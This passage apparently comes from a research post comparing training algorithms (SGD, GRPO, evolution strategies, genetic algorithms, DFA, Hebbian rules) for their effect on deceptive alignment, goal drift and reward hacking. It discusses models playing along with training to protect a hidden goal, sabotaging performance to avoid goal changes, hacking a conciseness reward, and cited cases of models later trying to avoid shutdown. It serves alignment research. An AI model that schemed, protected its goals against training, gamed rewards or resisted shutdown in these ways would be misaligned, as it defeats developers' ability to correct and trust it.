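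Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, objects that the term path dependence combines separate questions: whether different starting weights change the result, whether a slightly different training procedure does, and whether it matters that SGD has to build a model in small steps. In evolution, for example, the small steps could matter even if every rerun gave the same result. Wheeled animals may be so hard to reach by small improvements that no rerun would produce them.

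This weakens the link between Hubinger's two cases and his evidence. He cites the varied BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues as a sign of high path dependence, and the match Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling as a sign of low path dependence. Carlsmith points out that both results could hold at once, since random samples can differ from one another. Conversely, networks that grok may all reach the same algorithm because each has to build it in the same order. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters, and that deceptive alignment is more likely if it does.

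Step 4 is the most likely to fail the requirement for small steps. A goal of collecting coins for ever may give the model a reason to cooperate with training, but it isn't clear that a slightly longer time horizon brings slightly more reward. If it doesn't, the gradient won't push the model toward longer horizons. The model may also need new machinery to reason about its training, and a partly developed version may not help.

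Even if SGD can make the change, another goal may be closer. Early training already points the model towards something like the intended goal, so correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty could be easier than creating a long-term plan. But so many long-term goals would work that one of them may be closer still. Carlsmith compares this to a town with 100 Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese.

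Step 5 requires that training can improve a model's skills without changing its goals. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for money to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain after every brick. The altruist might come to love bricks and lose interest in charity. Skills and goals may likewise overlap in a network.

A goal that is cleanly separate from the skills also poses a problem. Once all long-term goals earn the same reward, nothing keeps the model's current goal from changing. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the point that the goal could "float around", for example from paperclips to staples. A model that expected this would have less reason to behave well, because doing so would no longer protect its goal.

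The simplicity argument may also be weaker than it looks. All three kinds of model must represent ideas such as honesty and human values to score well, so a deceptively aligned model is simpler only because it doesn't need the information that would make one of those ideas its goal. Carlsmith guesses that this advantage is smaller than the disadvantage of the extra reasoning the model must do.

Carlsmith puts the overall probability of this kind of deception at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its situation, if developers train it with ordinary pretraining and human feedback. Wheaton gives a far lower estimate in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, arguing that such deception requires four properties, the first of which is goal-directed behaviour.

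### Later accounts based on selection

More recent work relies less on the choice between high and low path dependence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a model produce rewarded behaviour. It describes three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest reward. A model could pursue reward itself or something closely tied to it, pursue a long-term goal that scoring well would help it achieve, or have a collection of narrow habits that together score well.

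Hubinger's three kinds of model largely exclude those that pursue reward. He considers such models unlikely because they would have to represent their reward signal, which is hard to specify in terms of what they know about the world. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* instead calls reward-seeking a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning. The two disagree partly about which concepts a model can easily represent, which may depend more on its pretraining data than on the learning algorithm used afterwards.

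The behavioural selection model assumes that current motivations depend mainly on what training rewards overall. Strong path dependence would undermine this assumption. For example, an AI that tries a form of cheating early on, is penalised and never tries it again may finish training without discovering a subtler version that would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* identifies another gap in the model, which is that a capable AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them.

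### Do early goals last?

The early stage of training that Hubinger's argument depends on is mostly over before ES or GRPO fine-tuning begins. The model already has habits from gradient-based pretraining, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that such habits still substantially influence current language models after reinforcement learning. Comparing ES and GRPO on a pretrained model therefore tests whether existing goals persist, not how goals first form.

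The two methods could preserve early lessons differently because they explore differently. GRPO can reinforce only actions that the model samples. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the model generated eight answers to each of 200 prompts in each pass through the data, or 1,600 answers per pass. If early penalties reduced the probability of a trick to one in a million answers, the model would sample it about once in 625 passes. The model could then avoid the trick for the rest of training, even if the trick would later earn reward.

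ES explores by perturbing the model's weights, and the perturbations stay the same size as the model becomes more certain of its answers. A perturbed copy could therefore return to an abandoned trick even when the unperturbed model almost never uses it. But Qiu and colleagues have each copy give only its most probable answer, so the perturbation must be large enough to make the trick the top choice. What the model learned early should be easier to reverse under ES if small weight changes can do that, and harder if they can't. No experiment has made this comparison.

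For networks trained from scratch, the evidence on early training is about features, not goals. Blurring the images early on can have lasting effects on gradient-trained classifiers, and the equations suggest that DFA would show a weaker version of the same competition between features. If goals behave like features, a proxy goal learned early could block a better one. That is a large assumption, because a small image classifier has nothing much like a goal.

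### Can the learner reach a long-term goal?

A short calculation shows how Carlsmith's objection to step 4 applies to different learners. Suppose the reward stays flat until one weight rises by a distance t, and then jumps. The gradient is zero on the flat part, so SGD never starts moving.

ES adds random noise of scale σ to the weight in each copy. If the threshold t is 2σ, about 2.3% of copies cross it, so in a population of 30 at least one crosses in about half of all steps. If t is 5σ, only about one copy in 3.5 million crosses.

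When one copy out of 30 gains the extra reward and the others tie, standardising gives that copy a score of √29. The centre therefore moves along its noise by

(α/N) · √29 · ε, or about 0.09σε when α = σ/2

This is only 9% of the distance to the successful copy, so ES needs repeated successes in the same direction to cross the threshold. A genetic algorithm that keeps its best network unchanged makes the whole jump in one step.

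Step 4 therefore looks easiest for a genetic algorithm, harder for ES and hardest for SGD. But ES has only a limited advantage over SGD, because its noise along any one direction is tiny. Hoy and colleagues used a σ of 0.0015, so a threshold at 2σ is only 0.003 units away, while GRPO moved their model a full unit to learn the Countdown puzzle. More distant thresholds would matter only if many different directions led to a suitable goal, as Carlsmith's restaurant comparison suggests.

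The same reasoning applies to one way a model might try to protect its goal. Carlsmith describes a model that checks its own goal and performs badly if the goal has changed, so that SGD avoids changing it. He doubts that any model without vastly superhuman ability could do this. It should be harder still under ES, because random perturbations would alter the goal or the check in many copies. Those copies would score badly, and optimising the smoothed objective would move the centre towards weights without such a fragile mechanism.

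### Which weights does an update change?

Hubinger's argument treats each update as a targeted improvement, and GRPO's updates come fairly close to this. Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO's changes to a typical weight matrix were spread over the equivalent of 60 to 103 directions, compared with about 1,100 for ES. An ES update is therefore almost certain to change any weights that hold a goal, but most of that change is unrelated to whether the goal helps.

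Large changes in weights don't necessarily produce similarly large changes in behaviour. Abdi and colleagues report that ES moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did, but Ba and colleagues point out that larger movements don't consistently damage a model's other abilities.

Some changes outside the training task are consistent between seeds. Hoy and colleagues used ES to train models on Countdown and mathematics before training them on chemistry. The models' chemistry accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.5% before the chemistry training began, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across the three seeds. If goals depend on the same weights as useful skills, ES might also change goals in a consistent direction.

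DFA can also update weights that have no effect on the output. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, the unit doesn't affect the output. Backpropagation sends the error through those outgoing weights, so the unit's incoming weights receive no update. DFA sends the error through a fixed random matrix instead, so the incoming weights change whenever the unit is active and the output is wrong. Weights that don't affect the output can therefore keep changing until the error disappears, in a direction that depends on the feedback matrix.

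Rules based on a broadcast reward can also credit bystanders. Let e be the recent activity of a connection, R the reward and R̄ the average reward. A simple rule is

Δw = η (R − R̄) e

If a connection's activity is unrelated to reward, these changes average out to zero and leave only random drift. If the rule omits R̄ and rewards are always positive, every active connection grows stronger, including any that happen to support an irrelevant goal. A purely Hebbian rule doesn't push the network towards reward at all, so Hubinger's argument about models that play along doesn't apply.

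### Does a reward-neutral goal stay put?

Exact gradient descent doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the loss, but weight decay multiplies it by about e^(−ηλT) over T steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, about 5% of the weight remains. With the same weight decay but a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, it loses only 0.1%. A goal stored in such weights could therefore disappear during a long pretraining run but survive a short fine-tuning run. Weight decay would also make runs more alike, because it pulls the weights towards zero in every run.

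GRPO is noisier than exact gradient descent because it uses only a sample of answers. If a goal influences a model's choice of words without affecting its reward, GRPO will sometimes make those words more likely by chance. Only weights that don't affect the probabilities of the sampled answers are free of this noise.

Under ES, almost all weights drift. Let G be a number that describes some feature of a goal, such as how far ahead the model plans, and let c be the sensitivity of G to small changes in the weights. If G doesn't affect reward, one perturbed copy changes it by about σc. After T steps, the centre has changed it by about

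α√(T/N) · c

With α = σ/2, as in the experiments of Hoy and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues, the centre has drifted as much as a typical copy after 4N steps, or 120 steps with 30 copies. After 1,000 steps, it has drifted 2.9 times as much.

To test a model without training it, researchers could add random noise of about three times σ to its weights and check whether a known goal survives. If it does, drift alone would probably not remove the goal in 1,000 ES steps. Nobody has shown where a language model stores a goal, or whether such noise would change one.

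Drift would also be limited, because in Hubinger's step 5 the goal can change freely only while it still gives the model a reason to play along with training. Copies that lose this reason score worse, so ES moves the centre away from goals that don't provide it. The goal could change from paperclips to staples without the model becoming honest. But if the model knew that ES would change its goal anyway, it might have less reason to play along, as Carlsmith argues for SGD.

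MeZO should cause less drift than ES late in training, and a genetic algorithm should cause more. A lineage in a genetic algorithm doesn't average over many perturbations, so with the same σ and mutation in every generation, it drifts about 2√N times as far as an ES centre in the same number of steps, or about 11 times as far when N is 30.

Training a population adds chance through selection. If two goals earn equal reward and 30% of the networks have one of them, Kimura's formula gives that goal a 30% chance of taking over the population. Its chance can be higher if it happens to arise in the same network as a useful skill, because selection copies the whole network. Population-based training can also spread a goal along with a skill whenever a weak member copies a strong one.

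### Reward hacking under ES

The closest measurement to these predictions concerns reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as behaviour that maximises the reward while bypassing or damaging the intended objective. Qiu and colleagues observed it in the conciseness experiment described earlier. The reward depended only on length, so a short string of nonsense could score as well as a short correct answer.

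GRPO sometimes exploited this loophole by producing short answers made of meaningless symbols. This happened when the penalty for moving away from the original model was 0 or 0.01, but not when it was 0.0167 or more. ES never hacked the reward, even without this penalty.

ES avoided hacking without getting a lower reward than the GRPO models that didn't hack. At the two low penalties, those GRPO models averaged 0.867 and 0.871, slightly less than ES at either setting. ES also didn't always stay closer to the original model. The GRPO models that trained without a penalty and didn't hack had an average KL divergence of 0.861, close to that of ES at its higher noise level.

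Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO samples token by token, which gives it many chances to find a single symbol that exploits the reward. The second is that ES optimises reward across a neighbourhood of weights, and they argue that when a model has hacked the reward, models with nearby weights usually score poorly.

The second explanation is plausible but untested. It requires that small weight changes make a hacked model lose reward, but a model that has learned to write short nonsense might keep doing so after a small change. Researchers could test this by adding noise of the size ES uses to the weights of the hacked GRPO models and measuring their reward. If the reward stayed high, the explanation would fail, and the way each method explores would become the more likely cause.

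The experiment also had only eight ES runs across the two settings. If ES hacked the reward in 31% of runs, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the eight did. The loophole was also unusually simple. ES might find other loopholes, especially if they work over a wide region of weights.

### Why less hacking doesn't mean better goals

The conciseness experiment measured the models' outputs but not their motivations. A model that gives short correct answers may aim to help, to please a grader, or have no general aim. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on the motivation behind it. A deceptively aligned model could avoid an obvious hack because it expected developers to notice.

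A model may instead not hack because it never found the loophole. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without hacks that would have earned reward because they never tried them. A GRPO model that writes nonsense symbols may not have any goal beyond a narrow habit.

Reward hacking may still influence goals. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models trained on harmless hacks, such as gaming a measure of poetry, later expressed a desire for dictatorship or tried to avoid shutdown. If ES produces fewer hacks, it might remove one cause of such behaviour. ES could also make models more or less likely to generalise in this way from the hacks that do occur.

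Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES is less likely to remove a model's ethical safeguards and may make alignment easier. The drift results give some reason to doubt this. A task reward doesn't usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so ES could weaken refusals the same way it weakened some earlier skills. Neither effect has been tested directly.

The same survey notes that reward models, networks trained to score answers, are very sensitive to their random seeds. Two runs could therefore end with different goals because their reward models differed, whichever learner the developers used. An experiment that tests the learner's effect should give every run the same reward model.

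In a direct experiment, researchers would plant a known goal in a set of models and fine-tune each one on a task where that goal made no difference to reward, using ES, GRPO and MeZO with many seeds. They would add random noise of the same size as the ES drift to other models with the same goal, but not train them. They would then test all the models in situations where the planted goal and the intended one led to different actions. If the planted goal faded equally in the ES and noise groups, drift would be the likely cause. If it faded only under ES, the reward must have affected it.

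### Predictions for each learner

In the table, "measured" marks results observed in an experiment, and "inferred" marks predictions that follow from the update rule or from related measurements. "Conjectured" predictions also depend on untested assumptions about how networks hold goals. The measured results concern weights, scores or behaviour, because no study has measured goals across these learners.

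| Learner | If path dependence is high | If path dependence is low | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | An early goal stays once it stops affecting reward, unless weight decay removes it (conjectured) | Runs share the simplest goal that scores well (conjectured) | BERT runs from one pretrained model generalised differently (measured) |
| GRPO | Early penalties stop the model from trying some actions again (inferred) | Runs find the same high-reward behaviour despite early penalties (conjectured) | Some runs hacked the conciseness reward at low penalties (measured) |
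| ES | Neutral goals drift, and differ more between seeds as training continues (conjectured) | Runs keep goals that are common among high-scoring models near the pretrained one (conjectured) | Weights drifted as a random walk, and no conciseness run hacked the reward (measured) |
| MeZO | Neutral goals drift early and settle as the slope shrinks (conjectured) | Runs resemble ES runs with the same objective and noise (inferred) | Final task scores varied little across three seeds (measured) |
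| Genetic algorithm | A neutral goal takes over by luck or alongside a useful skill (conjectured) | Separate populations reach the same goal (conjectured) | Performance on Atari games was similar overall to that of ES and gradient methods (measured) |
| Population-based training | Members inherit the goal of one successful founder (conjectured) | Separate populations agree whichever founder wins (conjectured) | All final members of each of two populations shared one founder (measured) |
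| DFA | Runs with the same feedback matrices tend to share a goal (conjectured) | Runs share a goal even with different feedback matrices (conjectured) | Shared feedback matrices led to similar weights (measured) |
| Local rule with broadcast reward | Early successes strengthen whatever was active, including irrelevant habits (inferred) | Later rewards remove those habits in every run (conjectured) | Local rules gave more variable generalisation in recurrent networks trained with error signals (measured) |
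| Hebbian rule without reward | Early preferences among inputs can last under BCM (inferred) | Under Oja's rule, runs find the same main pattern in the inputs (inferred) | In a simulation, a BCM unit settled on one stimulus when its threshold adapted quickly (measured) |
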